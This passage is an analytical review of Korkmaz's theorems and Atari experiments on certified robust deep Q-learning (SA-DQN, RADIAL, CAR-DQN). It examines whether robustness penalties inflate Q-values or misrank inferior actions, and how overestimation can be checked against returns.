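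The Q-function is again linear. Korkmaz gives each state a list of features and each action a list of weights. She arranges the features so that, with a suitable choice of axes, they equal the true values of the three actions, which makes s₁ (1, 0.25, 0.30) and s₂ (0.25, 1, 0.30). The correct weights are then (1, 0, 0) for action 1, (0, 1, 0) for action 2, and (0, 0, 1) for action 3, so each action's weights pick out the feature equal to its value.

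The worst perturbation in s₁ lowers the first feature and raises the third by equal amounts, because action 3 is the strongest competitor to action 1 (Proposition 3.5). With ε = 0.1, each feature can change by 0.1/√2, or about 0.071. The value of action 1 falls from 1 to 0.929, and that of action 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.371. Action 1 still leads by 0.559, so the penalty for s₁ is −0.559. The penalty for s₂ is the same by symmetry, and the total is −1.117.

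Proposition 3.6 shows that a different set of weights has a lower penalty. Korkmaz multiplies the weights of actions 1 and 2 by 1 + λ and those of action 3 by 1 − λ. (This λ is unrelated to the CAR-DQN setting of the same name.) With λ = 0.1, the values in s₁ change from 1, 0.25 and 0.30 to 1.1, 0.275 and 0.27. The best action's value is now 10% too high, and the other two actions have swapped ranks. Action 2, now the strongest competitor, trails the best action by 0.669 at the worst input, so the total penalty falls to −1.339.

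The wrong values also raise the temporal-difference (TD) loss, but only slightly. The target for action 1 in s₁ is 0.10 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09, which is 0.01 below the action's new value, because the inflated value of the next state also raises the target. The errors for actions 2 and 3 are 0.065 and 0.12, and the mean squared error over all six state-action pairs is 0.006. The complete loss therefore falls from −1.117 to −1.333, even though only Q\* fits the rewards perfectly.

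Korkmaz gives the general proof in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*. She shows that the TD loss is below 4λ² and states that, for λ below 1/4, this bound is less than λ, and λ is less than the fall in the penalty. She allows any ε below 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the last inequality doesn't hold for all of these values. Her formulas guarantee only that the penalty falls by more than 2λ(1 − ε√2), which is at least λ when ε is at most 1/(2√2) (about 0.35). With ε = 0.7 and the other numbers as above, the penalty falls by only about 0.052, which is less than λ = 0.1. The complete loss still falls in that case because the TD loss is much smaller than its upper bound. For any ε below 1/√2, the theorem also holds if λ is small enough and δ and η are close enough together.

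Korkmaz defines the penalty with a separate limit on the change in each feature, as in the Atari experiments, but her proof limits the straight-line distance between the true and perturbed states. This further mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion. With a separate limit of 0.1 on each of the three features, the penalty would fall from −1.000 to −1.210.

### The missing floor

In this problem, Q\* is already robust, because a perturbation of s₁ or s₂ must be at least 0.49 long to change the highest-valued action, nearly five times the permitted 0.1. Theorem 3.7 therefore shows that a penalty can still change the values when there is no robustness left to gain. It doesn't show that an agent must give up accurate values to become robust.

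The penalty might distort Q-values because it is negative and has no lower limit. If training multiplies all the weights of a linear Q-function by 1.1, every difference between two actions grows by 10%, including the best action's lead at the worst input. The penalty then becomes 10% more negative, but the agent is no safer, because the same perturbations still change its choice of action.

The SA-DQN penalty, as Zhang and colleagues define it, can't fall below −c in any state. The next table gives the loss with and without this floor. It also includes two Q-functions that Korkmaz doesn't consider. One multiplies all the values by 1.1. The other raises the best action's value and lowers action 3's, as Korkmaz's does, but leaves the worst action at its true value. The floor doesn't change the TD loss.

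| Values of actions 1, 2 and 3 in s₁ | Penalty without floor | TD loss | Total without floor | Total with a floor of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25, 0.30 (true) | −1.117 | 0 | −1.117 | −1.000 |
| 1.1, 0.275, 0.33 (all scaled up) | −1.229 | 0.003 | −1.226 | −0.997 |
| 1.1, 0.275, 0.27 (Korkmaz) | −1.339 | 0.006 | −1.333 | −0.994 |
| 1.1, 0.25, 0.27 (order kept) | −1.375 | 0.008 | −1.367 | −0.992 |

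With a floor of −0.5, the penalty is −0.5 in each state for all four Q-functions, so only the TD loss differs between them, and the true values have the lowest total. With a floor of −1, none of the penalties reaches the floor, so the full incentive to distort the values remains. The outcome depends on whether the best action's true lead at the worst input, here 0.559, is larger or smaller than c.

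A small c doesn't remove the problem everywhere, because some decisions are closer than this one. Suppose the second-best and worst actions have true values of 0.80 and 0.75, and c is 0.1. The best action leads by 0.059 at the worst input, so the agent is safe, but the penalty hasn't reached its floor. With λ = 0.035, Korkmaz's construction changes the best action's value in s₁ from 1 to 1.035, the second-best's from 0.80 to 0.772, and the worst's from 0.75 to 0.776. The two inferior actions are again in the wrong order, and the total loss falls from −0.117 to −0.199.

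The floor limits the distortion, because once the best action leads by c throughout the ball, distorting the values further doesn't lower the penalty. A floor of 0 would remove the incentive to distort whenever Q\* is robust, since its penalty and TD loss would both be 0 and no other Q-function could have a lower total. But SA-DQN requires the best action to lead by 1, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, so its floor is −1, which is too low to remove the incentive in Korkmaz's example. Their paper points out that when two Q-values naturally differ by less than 1, the network has to raise the higher one and lower the other. Such small gaps are probably common in Atari games, where many decisions matter little, such as where to move the paddle when the ball is far away.

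### Why the inferior actions change places

In Korkmaz's example, inflated values and misordered actions have different causes. Scaling up all the weights inflates the values without changing their order. The order changes because each action uses the same weights in both states. Action 2 is best in s₂, so the penalty there pushes its weights up, which also raises its value in s₁, where it is the worst action. Action 3 is the strongest competitor to the best action in both states, so the penalty pushes its weights down in both.

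Gradient descent from the true values, Q\*, initially moves in the direction that Korkmaz describes. Korkmaz cites Danskin's theorem, which states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the input where the maximum occurs, provided there is only one such input. Training can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and adjust the weights. Starting from the true values, a small step of size t down the penalty's gradient changes the values in s₁ by about +1.10t for action 1, +0.59t for action 2 and −1.70t for action 3. Actions 2 and 3 would become equal at 0.263 when t reaches about 0.022. The TD loss opposes this movement, but its gradient is zero at the true values, so its effect is negligible at first.

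The order need not end up reversed, though. The penalty in each state depends only on the strongest competitor. Once action 3 is no longer that competitor, pushing it further down brings no benefit, and the penalty starts to push action 2 down instead. The values in the last row of the table, 1.1, 0.25 and 0.27, keep the inferior actions in their true order, and their total loss of −1.367 is lower than the −1.333 of Korkmaz's solution. A linear Q-function can produce these values with weights of about (1.107, −0.027, 0) for action 1, (−0.027, 1.107, 0) for action 2 and (0, 0, 0.9) for action 3.

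This doesn't contradict Korkmaz's theorem, which compares her solution only with Q\*, but it weakens the inference from the theorem to trained agents. The example gives a good reason to expect the penalty to push the second-best action's value towards the values of the actions below it. Whether their order then changes depends on how the network shares its weights between states, and small errors from other sources could easily determine the order of actions whose values are almost equal.

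Korkmaz argues from this that training should widen action gaps only as far as it can without changing the order of the inferior actions. Earlier research had suggested that wider gaps reduce overestimation, but in her example the best action's overestimation grows as the gap widens from 0.70 to 0.825. Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird devised and Bellemare and colleagues later analysed, widens gaps without changing the inferior actions' order, whereas the SA-DQN penalty acts on one competing action at a time.

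She considers this order so important partly because of brain imaging studies in which people's brain activity reflected the values of options they rejected as well as those they chose. She regards a robust agent's loss of such information as a departure from natural intelligence. These studies may be a reason to care about the order, but neither proof relies on them.

### The weight of the penalty and the moving target

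Korkmaz adds the penalty to the TD loss at full weight, while Zhang and colleagues gave it a weight, κ, of at most 0.02. In the main example, the distorted values lower the penalty by 0.222 and raise the TD loss by 0.0062, so they reduce the total loss only if κ is above about 0.028, which is larger than any weight used for SA-DQN.

A smaller weight doesn't refute the theorem, because different values can restore the result. If the worst action has a true value of 0.295 instead of 0.25, λ = 0.01 is enough to reverse the order. The values in s₁ become 1.01, 0.298 and 0.297, and the total loss falls for any κ above about 0.003. But the two actions whose order is reversed differ in true value by only 0.005, so confusing them would do almost no harm. In this family of examples, a small weight can favour a reversal only between actions that are nearly equal in true value.

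The calculation so far lets the targets change with the Q-values. In a deep Q-network, the target network keeps the targets fixed between refreshes. With targets fixed at the true values, Korkmaz's solution has a TD loss of 0.0038 instead of 0.0062, and the weight needed to make it worthwhile falls to about 0.017. The largest of Zhang and colleagues' weights, 0.02, would then be just large enough. The solution that keeps the order has a lower TD loss of 0.0036, so it is better than Korkmaz's on both terms, whatever the weight.

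A fixed target holds the values in place only until the next refresh. Suppose the penalty keeps the best action's value 0.01 above its target. After the first round of training, the value is 1.01. The refreshed network then gives a target of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.01 = 1.009, so the value rises to 1.019. This continues until the value reaches 1.1, where the target is 1.09. In general, a penalty that keeps the value p above its target eventually produces an overestimate of p/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the usual setting for Atari, a gap of 0.01 would lead to an overestimate of 1, equal to the largest reward an agent can receive in a single step.

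The inferior actions' values rise too, because their targets also contain the inflated value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, their targets go up by 0.09 while the best action's value goes up by 0.1. The best action's lead grows by only 0.01, so a floor on the penalty does little to cut short the general rise in values. Pushing down the second-best action's value doesn't spread the error to other values, because that value never enters a target as long as another action ranks higher.

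This asymmetry makes the case for overestimation stronger than the case for a wrong order of actions. Whenever the best action's lead is below the floor, the penalty pushes that action's value up, and Q-learning spreads the excess from state to state. The argument doesn't depend on a linear Q-function or a full-weight penalty, but it assumes that the push persists through many refreshes and that the TD loss doesn't cancel it. These assumptions may not hold in a real network, where many states share the same weights and their updates conflict.

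### RADIAL and CAR-DQN

Korkmaz presents her theory as an account of robust training in general, and her experiments include agents trained with RADIAL and CAR-DQN. Theorem 3.7 doesn't apply directly to either method, because their losses have a different form.

RADIAL's penalty, value difference times overlap, is never negative, and it is zero when the actions' intervals are far enough apart. In Korkmaz's problem with ε = 0.1, each action's interval extends 0.1 on either side of its true value. In s₁, the best action's interval starts at 0.9 and action 3's ends at 0.4, so they are 0.5 apart. The required margin is only 0.35, half the difference between the two values. The penalty for choosing the best action is therefore already zero, and inflating that action's value would not reduce it.

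If the agent has taken action 3, the penalty is small but positive, at 0.05 × 0.175, or about 0.009, because the intervals of actions 3 and 2 overlap. Reducing it means raising the Q-value of action 3 and lowering that of action 2, which is the opposite of the change in Korkmaz's solution. In her supplement, Korkmaz writes the RADIAL loss with the best action in place of the action taken. With this loss, both the penalty and the TD loss are exactly zero at the true values, so no other Q-function can have a lower loss.

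RADIAL could still distort Q-values. With ε above 0.175, the intervals of actions 1 and 3 would be too close together for the required margin, even though no perturbation of that size could change the agent's choice. The penalty would then push the best action's Q-value up and its competitor's down, as SA-DQN's penalty does. Any such distortion comes from loose bounds or large required margins, and a theorem about RADIAL would have to account for these.

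CAR-DQN has no separate penalty. Its loss measures the largest error within the ball. For a linear Q-function, this equals the error at the true state plus ε times the Euclidean norm of the action's weight vector. Scaling up the weights increases the second term, so the incentive behind Theorem 3.7 is absent.

The incentive is instead to shorten the weights, which could in principle make the values too low. In Korkmaz's problem, however, the CAR-DQN loss is lowest when the values of all six state-action pairs are exact, given ε = 0.1, targets equal to the true values and equal importance for every pair. The problem has three features but only two states, so the weights can shrink without changing the values. For action 3, their length can fall from 1 to about 0.32. Larger problems may not allow this, and CAR-DQN's usual weighting, which emphasises the largest errors, could change the result.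 If CAR-DQN agents turn out to have inflated or wrongly ordered values, Theorem 3.7 cannot be the explanation.

### How the two theories fit together

Korkmaz writes that there is an intrinsic trade-off between robustness and knowledge of the actions an agent doesn't choose. Li and colleagues conclude that making an agent more robust need not reduce its performance in undisturbed play. The theorems behind these positions don't contradict each other, although the positions sound incompatible.

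| Result | Q-functions it covers | Main assumption | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz, Theorem 3.3 | Linear | A near-tie in one of two states | Exact values are not ε-invariant, and an invariant alternative overestimates |
| Korkmaz, Theorem 3.7 | Linear | A specially built problem and a penalty without a floor | Some inflated, wrongly ordered values have a lower loss than Q\* |
| Li and colleagues, existence of a robust optimal policy | No restriction | No permitted perturbation changes the best action | Acting greedily on Q\* is optimal with and without an attack |

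Korkmaz proves that in at least one problem, robustness and accuracy conflict or the loss favours wrong values. This doesn't rule out problems where neither happens. Li and colleagues prove that a policy with the desired properties exists in every problem that satisfies their assumption, but the existence of such a policy doesn't mean that a particular loss leads to it.

Li and colleagues' result concerns the return an agent earns, while Korkmaz's concerns the accuracy of its Q-values. In both of her theorems, the distorted Q-function still ranks the best action first in every state, so the agent would play perfectly.

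Korkmaz's three-action problem satisfies Li and colleagues' assumption, because its two states are more than 1 apart and a perturbation of 0.1 can't make one look like the other. Acting greedily on Q\* is therefore both optimal and robust, as their theorem predicts, but the floorless penalty still favours other values. A supporter of Li and colleagues could reasonably take this as evidence against the penalty rather than against robustness. Li and colleagues also blame the unstable training of rival methods on penalties that conflict with the TD loss. In her supplement, Korkmaz describes their proof as valid under its assumptions.

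Theorem 3.3 points to a gap in Li and colleagues' account. Its two states are also too far apart for a small perturbation to turn one into the other, but a linear Q-function that is exact in both states assigns the wrong action to some inputs between them. These inputs never occur as states, but an attacker can show them to the agent. Li and colleagues' existence theorem allows any Q-function, so it doesn't establish whether a network of limited size can be exact on the real states and also correct on every perturbed copy of them.

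Neither theory predicts where training ends up. Korkmaz compares the loss at two points but doesn't show that gradient descent would move from one to the other, or that it would stop there. A real SA-DQN agent also doesn't start from Q\*, since the penalty begins a quarter of the way through training, when the Q-values are still rough estimates.

Li and colleagues prove that, if rewards and transitions change gradually between neighbouring states, repeatedly applying their modified Bellman update leads at least to a solution near Q\*. The proof covers exact updates to a complete Q-function, not a neural network that learns from samples. They also warn that when the loss they use in practice becomes very small, the error it stands in for may start to grow. The guarantee in the 2025 version of their work again applies to the optimal policy, not the network that training produces. Finding the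 size and direction of any distortion in Atari agents therefore requires measuring their Q-values.

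## Do certified agents rank their actions wrongly?

Certified agents probably rank some of their inferior actions wrongly, at least in the three Atari games where Korkmaz tested them. Making a certified agent take the action it ranked last hurt its performance less than making it take the action it ranked second. For standard agents, the last-ranked action did more harm in two of the games, as expected, and there was no clear order in the third. However, the test is indirect, and all the evidence comes from one researcher.

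The claim that certified agents rank their actions wrongly predates the theorems about the penalty. In the 2021 workshop paper *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz tested one robust method, SA-DQN, and one replacement action, the second-best. In 2026, Korkmaz added the lowest-ranked action and two more methods, RADIAL and CAR-DQN.

### Making the agent take its other choices

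To find out how an agent ranks the actions it doesn't choose, Korkmaz overrides some of its choices:

1. The agent plays normally, which gives a base score.
2. It plays again, but in a randomly chosen fraction Ω of the states, it has to take its i-th ranked action. In all other states, it takes its first choice.
3. The performance drop is the lost score as a share of the most the agent could lose: (base score − new score) / (base score − lowest possible score).
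4. Repeating the test with different values of Ω gives the performance-drop curve, P_i(Ω). P_w is the curve for the lowest-ranked action.

Suppose an agent normally scores 1,200 in a game whose lowest score is 0. When it has to take its second-ranked action in a quarter of the states, it scores 900, a drop of 0.25. Its score falls to 720 when it has to do so in half of the states, 600 in three quarters and 540 in all of them, for drops of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. The area under the curve of these drops against Ω, the fraction of states affected, is about 0.36. A straight line from no loss at Ω = 0 to total loss at Ω = 1 would have an area of 0.5 under it.

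Korkmaz says that one curve "τ-dominates" another if its area is larger by more than τ. She doesn't fix a value for τ and draws her conclusions from domination at any positive value, so in practice she only compares the areas. One curve can dominate another even if they cross.

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, taking a lower-ranked action should lose at least as much as taking a higher-ranked one, so P_w should lie above P₂. Q-function B in the earlier paddle example would fail this test, because it ranks moving right second and staying put last, when moving right actually loses 6 and staying put loses only 1.

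### What the second-best action can show

In 2021, Korkmaz compared an SA-DQN agent with a standard agent, both using Double DQN, and averaged the results over 10 episodes. The standard agent lost less of its score when forced to take its second-best action. In BankHeist, its drop never exceeded 0.55, even when it was forced to do this in a large fraction of the states. Korkmaz concluded that standard agents value their inferior actions more accurately. She suggested that SA-DQN training puts more weight on keeping the top action unchanged than on computing the values correctly.

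But a large drop doesn't show that a Q-value is wrong. If the second-best action loses 5 and its Q-value is 5 below the best action's, the agent has predicted the loss correctly, even though the drop is large. Judging the accuracy of the values requires comparing the predicted loss with the actual loss, and this test measures only the actual loss.

Comparing agents is still informative because they play the same game. If one agent loses far more reward than another when forced to take its second choice, it may be picking poorer alternatives. But it may instead recover badly from a forced move, or its style of play may lead it into states where any alternative to the best move loses a lot of reward. Testing only the second-best action can't distinguish between these explanations.

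### The reversal

The lowest-ranked action provides a better test because it allows a comparison within a single agent. Korkmaz gives the areas under both curves for three of the four usual games, all except Pong. The last column below shows the difference between the two areas, which is negative when the "worst" action reduced performance less than the second-best.

| Game | Agent | Second-best action | Worst action | Worst minus second-best |
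|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 ± 0.04 | 0.398 ± 0.011 | 0.207 |
| | Certified | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.011 | −0.138 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.393 ± 0.002 | 0.146 |
| | Certified | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.345 ± 0.011 | −0.069 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 | 0.009 |
| | Certified | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.241 ± 0.007 | −0.110 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. If the errors in the two areas are independent, the certified agents' areas are reversed by about 11 standard errors in BankHeist, 4 in RoadRunner and 10 in Freeway. The standard agents' areas are in the expected order by 5 standard errors in BankHeist and 16 in RoadRunner. In Freeway, the standard agent's areas differ by less than one standard error, so the test gives no evidence that it ranks its two kinds of mistake correctly there.

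The table also helps to rule out the other explanations for the second-best result. An agent that recovered badly from forced moves, or often reached states where mistakes are more harmful, should lose more than a standard agent with any inferior action. In all three games, the certified agents lose more with the second-best action but less with the worst one. Wrong ranking explains both differences, because an agent that ranks a harmful action second and a fairly harmless one last will have a higher P₂ curve and a lower P_w curve.

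A reversal like this would weaken attacks that aim at the lowest-valued action, such as the one by Pattanaik and colleagues. Judging by the areas, making the certified agents take that action does less damage than making them take the second-best one, by about 31% in BankHeist and Freeway and 17% in RoadRunner. A tester who used only the lowest-valued action would conclude that the certified agents cope better with forced mistakes than the standard agents, while a tester who used the second-best action would conclude the opposite.

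Whatever their cause, the second-best results matter in practice when a fault or a safety rule sometimes blocks an agent's first choice and it falls back on its second. The certified agent then loses more than the standard agent, with an area 2.4 times as large in BankHeist, 1.7 times in RoadRunner and 1.2 times in Freeway.

### One mistake or many

Korkmaz starts from a test in which the agent takes the i-th action in one random state and the highest-valued action from then on, which matches the definition of a Q-value. But one forced action usually changes the score very little, and she goes on to force many in the same episode. At Ω = 0.5, the agent has only about a one in 1,000 chance of choosing freely for the next ten steps.

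With repeated mistakes, an agent that ranks its actions perfectly can produce a reversal. Suppose an agent walks along a road for 100 steps and has three actions:

- Walking on earns 1 point and keeps it on the road.
- Cutting the corner earns 0.9 and takes it to a ledge. On the ledge, the best action earns 1 and returns it to the road, while any other action ends the game.
- Stopping earns 0 and keeps it on the road.

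If the agent plays perfectly afterward, cutting the corner lowers its score by 0.1 and stopping lowers it by 1, so cutting the corner is the second-best action on the road and stopping is the worst. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of an override. If the override forces the agent to take its worst action, the agent never reaches the ledge and loses about 10% of its score. If the override forces the second-best action, the agent sometimes reaches the ledge, where it has to make another mistake, and it loses about 35%.

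In this example, an agent that wrongly ranked stopping above cutting the corner would pass the test. An agent with the wrong ranking can therefore score better on the area under the curves if the second-best action tends to lead to places where another mistake would lose a lot of reward.

The standard agents provide a partial check on this. If BankHeist and RoadRunner had this structure, a standard agent that ranked its actions correctly should show the reversal too, but the standard agents don't show it in either game. The structure could still explain the reversal if only the certified agents rank their actions correctly, or if the two kinds of agent play so differently that only certified agents reach states with this structure. Both seem less likely than a wrong ranking in the certified agents.

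Small values of Ω are a better test, because forced mistakes then seldom follow one another. In the road example, the order is correct when 1% of steps are overridden, since the agent loses about 0.6% with the second-best action and 1% with the worst. The curves cross at about 2%. Korkmaz reports that a certified agent's worst-action curve lies below its second-best curve for all Ω. If her measurements include fractions as small as 1%, this is strong evidence that repeated mistakes don't explain the reversed order. The areas under the curves can't show this, because they weight every value of Ω equally.

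Training clips rewards, so the game score also differs from what the agent learned to predict. Two rewards of 100 points count for more in training than one of 1,000. An agent could therefore rank its actions correctly by clipped rewards and still appear to rank them wrongly by game score. This might affect the results in RoadRunner and BankHeist, but not in Freeway, where each crossing earns one point. The certified agent shows a clear reversal in Freeway.

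### Actions that do the same thing

BankHeist and RoadRunner use all 18 Atari actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not. Many of these actions must often have nearly the same effect. For example, when a wall blocks the way left in BankHeist, pushing the joystick up or diagonally up and left may move the car identically.

Near-duplicate actions could account for part of the standard agents' low losses. If the second-ranked action is almost the same as the first, taking it barely reduces performance. A low P₂ curve then shows that the agent has recognised the duplicate, which is correct but less impressive than knowing what a different action would lead to.

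Duplicates could also explain how SA-DQN's penalty produces a reversal. The penalty favours a gap between the top action and its duplicate, even though both have the same true value, so it pushes the duplicate's learned value down towards the values of worse actions. If the duplicate competes closely with the top action in many states that share network weights, the penalty may push it below actions that are truly worse. The second-ranked action would then be harmful, and the lowest-ranked action might be the harmless duplicate. This resembles what happens to the second-best action in Korkmaz's three-action problem, but nobody has checked whether it happens in the Atari agents.

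If this is the cause, the ranking is still wrong, but the fault is narrower than a general loss of knowledge about inferior actions. A simple test would be to count how often an agent's lowest-ranked action has the same immediate effect as its first choice. Freeway is again an important case because it has only three actions (moving up, moving down and staying put), and these seldom have the same effect, except at the bottom of the screen, where the chicken can't move down. Duplicate actions are therefore unlikely to explain the reversal in Freeway.

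### RADIAL and CAR-DQN

Korkmaz doesn't name the certified method in her table of areas. She writes in the supplement that the main paper's experiments cover SA-DQN and CAR-DQN, while those on RADIAL are in the supplement. CAR-DQN has separate graphs, so the table probably describes SA-DQN.

For CAR-DQN and RADIAL, she presents curves without areas:

| Method | Second-best action, compared with a standard agent | Worst action, compared with a standard agent |
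|---|---|---|
| CAR-DQN | Larger drop | Smaller drop |
| RADIAL | Larger drop in BankHeist and RoadRunner | Smaller drop in RoadRunner, the only game shown |

Korkmaz describes the loss from taking the second-best action in RoadRunner as dramatic for RADIAL and relatively mild for the standard agent.

These comparisons don't establish a reversal, because they compare one agent with another rather than the actions of a single agent. For example, a standard agent might have areas of 0.25 for its second-best action and 0.39 for its worst, while a robust agent has 0.33 and 0.36. The robust agent would lose more than the standard agent with the second-best action and less with the worst, as Korkmaz reports, but its own two actions would still be in the right order. The evidence that RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents rank their actions wrongly is therefore weaker than the evidence in the table.

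If these agents do show the same fault, Korkmaz's theorem about the SA-DQN penalty can't explain it, because the theorem doesn't cover their losses. Perhaps any method that makes a network respond less to small changes in the image also makes it respond less to the details that distinguish one inferior action from another.

Another possible cause is extra training. The RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents in Li and colleagues' comparison had more training than the standard agent. Late in training, an agent seldom takes inferior actions, so the TD loss rarely corrects those actions' values. The values could therefore drift during the extra training even without a robustness term. If Korkmaz's certified agents also had extra training, they should be compared with a standard agent that trained for just as long.

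### Are the values random?

Korkmaz concludes from the reversal that certified training methods "assign random values to the counterfactual actions". Her figures don't fit this well. If an agent ranked its inferior actions at random in each state, taking its second-ranked action should lower performance about as much on average as taking its lowest-ranked one, and the two areas should be equal. In the certified agents, the areas differ by 4 to 11 standard errors, always in the wrong direction, which looks like a systematic error.

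The standard agent in Freeway comes closest to a random order, with areas of 0.302 and 0.311. Its two inferior actions may simply be equally bad, but the certified agent's areas of 0.351 and 0.241 in the same game suggest that the difference between inferior actions can matter. The two areas average 0.307 for the standard agent and 0.296 for the certified one, so the agents seem about equally sensitive to mistakes in Freeway and differ mainly in which inferior action they rank second.

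Korkmaz defines the curves for every rank but reports results only for the second and the last. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, this leaves 15 of the 17 inferior actions untested, and they could be in the right order, in reverse order or in no order. She also doesn't report a curve for an inferior action chosen at random. That curve would show whether the second-ranked action is worse than a random pick, or the lowest-ranked action is better than one.

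"Random" could also mean that the order is an accident of training, and that a second agent trained the same way could have a different one. The results can't rule this out. Korkmaz doesn't state how many episodes or separately trained agents each table entry is based on. If the standard errors reflect only variation between episodes, they show that the reversal is real for a particular agent, but not that the training method usually causes it. If there was one certified agent per game, and each had an even chance of a reversal, all three would show one in one case out of eight.

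The results for the second-best action are less likely to be an accident, since Korkmaz found the same difference from standard agents for SA-DQN in 2021 and for RADIAL and CAR-DQN in 2026. However, the 2026 paper repeats the 2021 statement about BankHeist, including the limit of 0.55, almost word for word. Some of the later results may therefore come from the same runs, in which case they don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

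### The comparison with people

Korkmaz's comparison with people draws partly on a 2016 brain imaging study by Klein-Flügge and colleagues, who scanned people choosing between options that differed in effort and reward. According to Korkmaz, they found a brain structure that encoded each option's value, and these values accurately predicted people's choices.

Certified agents also meet part of this description, since they have a value for every action and these values predict their choices perfectly. The difference would have to be in how accurately they value the actions they reject. In the supplement, Korkmaz describes the human standard as a "better than random perception of counterfactual actions". In her tests, the standard agents meet it in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but the Freeway result doesn't show that they do in that game. The certified agents don't meet it in any of the three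 games, though the doubts about repeated mistakes apply to this result.

This finding is much weaker than Korkmaz's claim that standard agents align with human decision-making. No people took part in her experiments. To show that an agent ranks actions as people do, researchers would have to ask players to rank the possible moves in a set of game positions and compare their rankings with the agent's. The brain studies can't replace that comparison, because they show that people represent the value of a rejected option, not how people would rank 18 joystick moves.

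People may also use the values of rejected options to inform later decisions, according to research that Korkmaz cites. A standard DQN agent, by contrast, never uses the order of its inferior actions, which is only a by-product of its training.

Korkmaz also writes that certified agents lose the ability to reason and generalise. Her tests don't measure either, because the agents play the games they trained on. In the ProcGen tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, robust agents scored as well as standard ones on new levels in two of three games. Those agents used PPO, which has no Q-values to rank, so the result doesn't settle the claim about DQN agents. It is, however, evidence against a general link between robust training and poor generalisation.

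### Has anyone else checked?

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted Korkmaz's 2026 paper. Peer reviewers rarely retrain the agents in the papers they assess, so acceptance doesn't mean the results have been replicated. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the action-replacement tests, for either the 2021 result or the reversal.

The test would be fairly easy to repeat. Oikarinen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues released trained agents, so it needs only a program that ranks the actions and sometimes overrides the agent's choice. Repeating it on the released agents would show only whether the reversal holds for those networks. To find out whether certified training usually produces the reversal, someone would have to train several agents with each method.

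## Are certified agents' Q-values too high?

SA-DQN's Q-values appear too high in Freeway, where Oikarinen and colleagues compared them with the rewards that followed in one episode. The evidence for other games and certified agents is less direct. Korkmaz found that certified agents assign a higher value to their best action than standard agents with similar scores do, which makes overestimation likely but doesn't measure it.

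### Higher values at similar scores

In 2021, Korkmaz hypothesized that certified agents might overestimate Q-values. She reasoned that Q-learning already tends to overestimate them, so putting more emphasis on the highest-ranked action risks making them too high. She didn't measure the values at that point.

In her 2026 paper, Korkmaz graphs the highest Q-value in each state for certified and standard agents. The certified agents' values are higher, although she describes the two kinds of agent as obtaining similar rewards, and she concludes that certified training produces biased values. She reports the same result for RADIAL in the supplement. She doesn't state the average difference in the text, and she infers the bias from the similar rewards instead of comparing each agent's values with its own returns.

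If two agents collect the same discounted rewards from the same states, accurate Q-values would be the same for both, so if their learned Q-values differ, at least one agent's are wrong. Suppose the certified agent's values average 12 and the standard agent's average 9. If both earn average discounted returns of 10, the certified agent's values are on average 2 too high and the standard agent's are 1 too low. If both earn 7, both agents overestimate. If both earn 12, the certified agent's average is correct and the standard agent's is 3 too low.

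The last case is unlikely, because standard agents rarely underestimate, as Nagarajan and colleagues found for Double DQN. If a standard agent's values are already too high, a certified agent with the same returns and higher values must overestimate by more. This supports Korkmaz's conclusion better than her own argument does, although Nagarajan and colleagues tested different agents from hers.

However, agents with similar scores can have different returns, because the returns that Q-values predict are discounted sums of clipped rewards, while the score is a plain total. Over a long game, the average return from each step is roughly the clipped reward per decision divided by 1 − γ, or about 100 times that reward when γ = 0.99. Suppose two Pong agents both win 21–0 with their points evenly spaced, one in 1,500 decisions and the other in 2,500. Their average returns are about 1.3 and 0.8,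 so the faster agent's Q-values should be about 60% higher even if both agents predict their returns accurately.

These effects of timing and clipping do not arise in Freeway, because each crossing earns one point and every game lasts about 2,000 decisions. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the standard agent made 33.9 crossings and SA-DQN made 30.0, which gives average returns of about 1.7 and 1.5. Accurate Q-values would therefore be about 0.2 lower for SA-DQN than for the standard agent. If SA-DQN's learned Q-values are higher than the standard agent's, SA-DQN overestimates by more.

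Even if certified agents' Q-values are too high, the robustness penalty might not be the cause. Korkmaz trained her standard agent with Double DQN, which reduces overestimation, whereas the formula Oikarinen and colleagues give for RADIAL's target uses the ordinary maximum. If her RADIAL agent learned from that target, its values could be higher for this reason alone. This explanation doesn't apply to SA-DQN, since the version she tested also uses Double DQN. RADIAL agents also usually train longer than the standard agents they start from, and value estimates can keep rising during training.

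### Checking predictions against returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues had a direct way to detect overestimation when they tested Double DQN. Applied to a certified agent, it would work like this:

1. The trained agent plays whole games, always taking its highest-valued action. At each step, the program records that action's Q-value and the clipped reward.
2. After the game, the program works backwards from the last step. The return at each step is the reward plus γ times the return at the next step.
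3. The program subtracts each return from the Q-value recorded at the same step and averages the differences over many games. A positive average means that the agent overestimates.

In the invented example below, γ is 0.9 and two agents take the same actions, so both score 2 and have the same returns.

| Step | Reward | Return from this step | Agent A's Q-value | Agent B's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
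| 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.38 |

Measured against the returns, agent B's Q-values are almost exactly right and agent A's are 0.30 too low. Comparing only the two agents' Q-values would make B look like the one that overestimates, because its values are higher.

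The test has to use the same clipping and discount factor as training. It also has to follow each game to the end, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. If the recording stops early, the returns come out too low and an accurate agent appears to overestimate. An average error near zero can also result from large overestimates and underestimates that cancel out. The test checks Q-values only for the actions the agent chooses.

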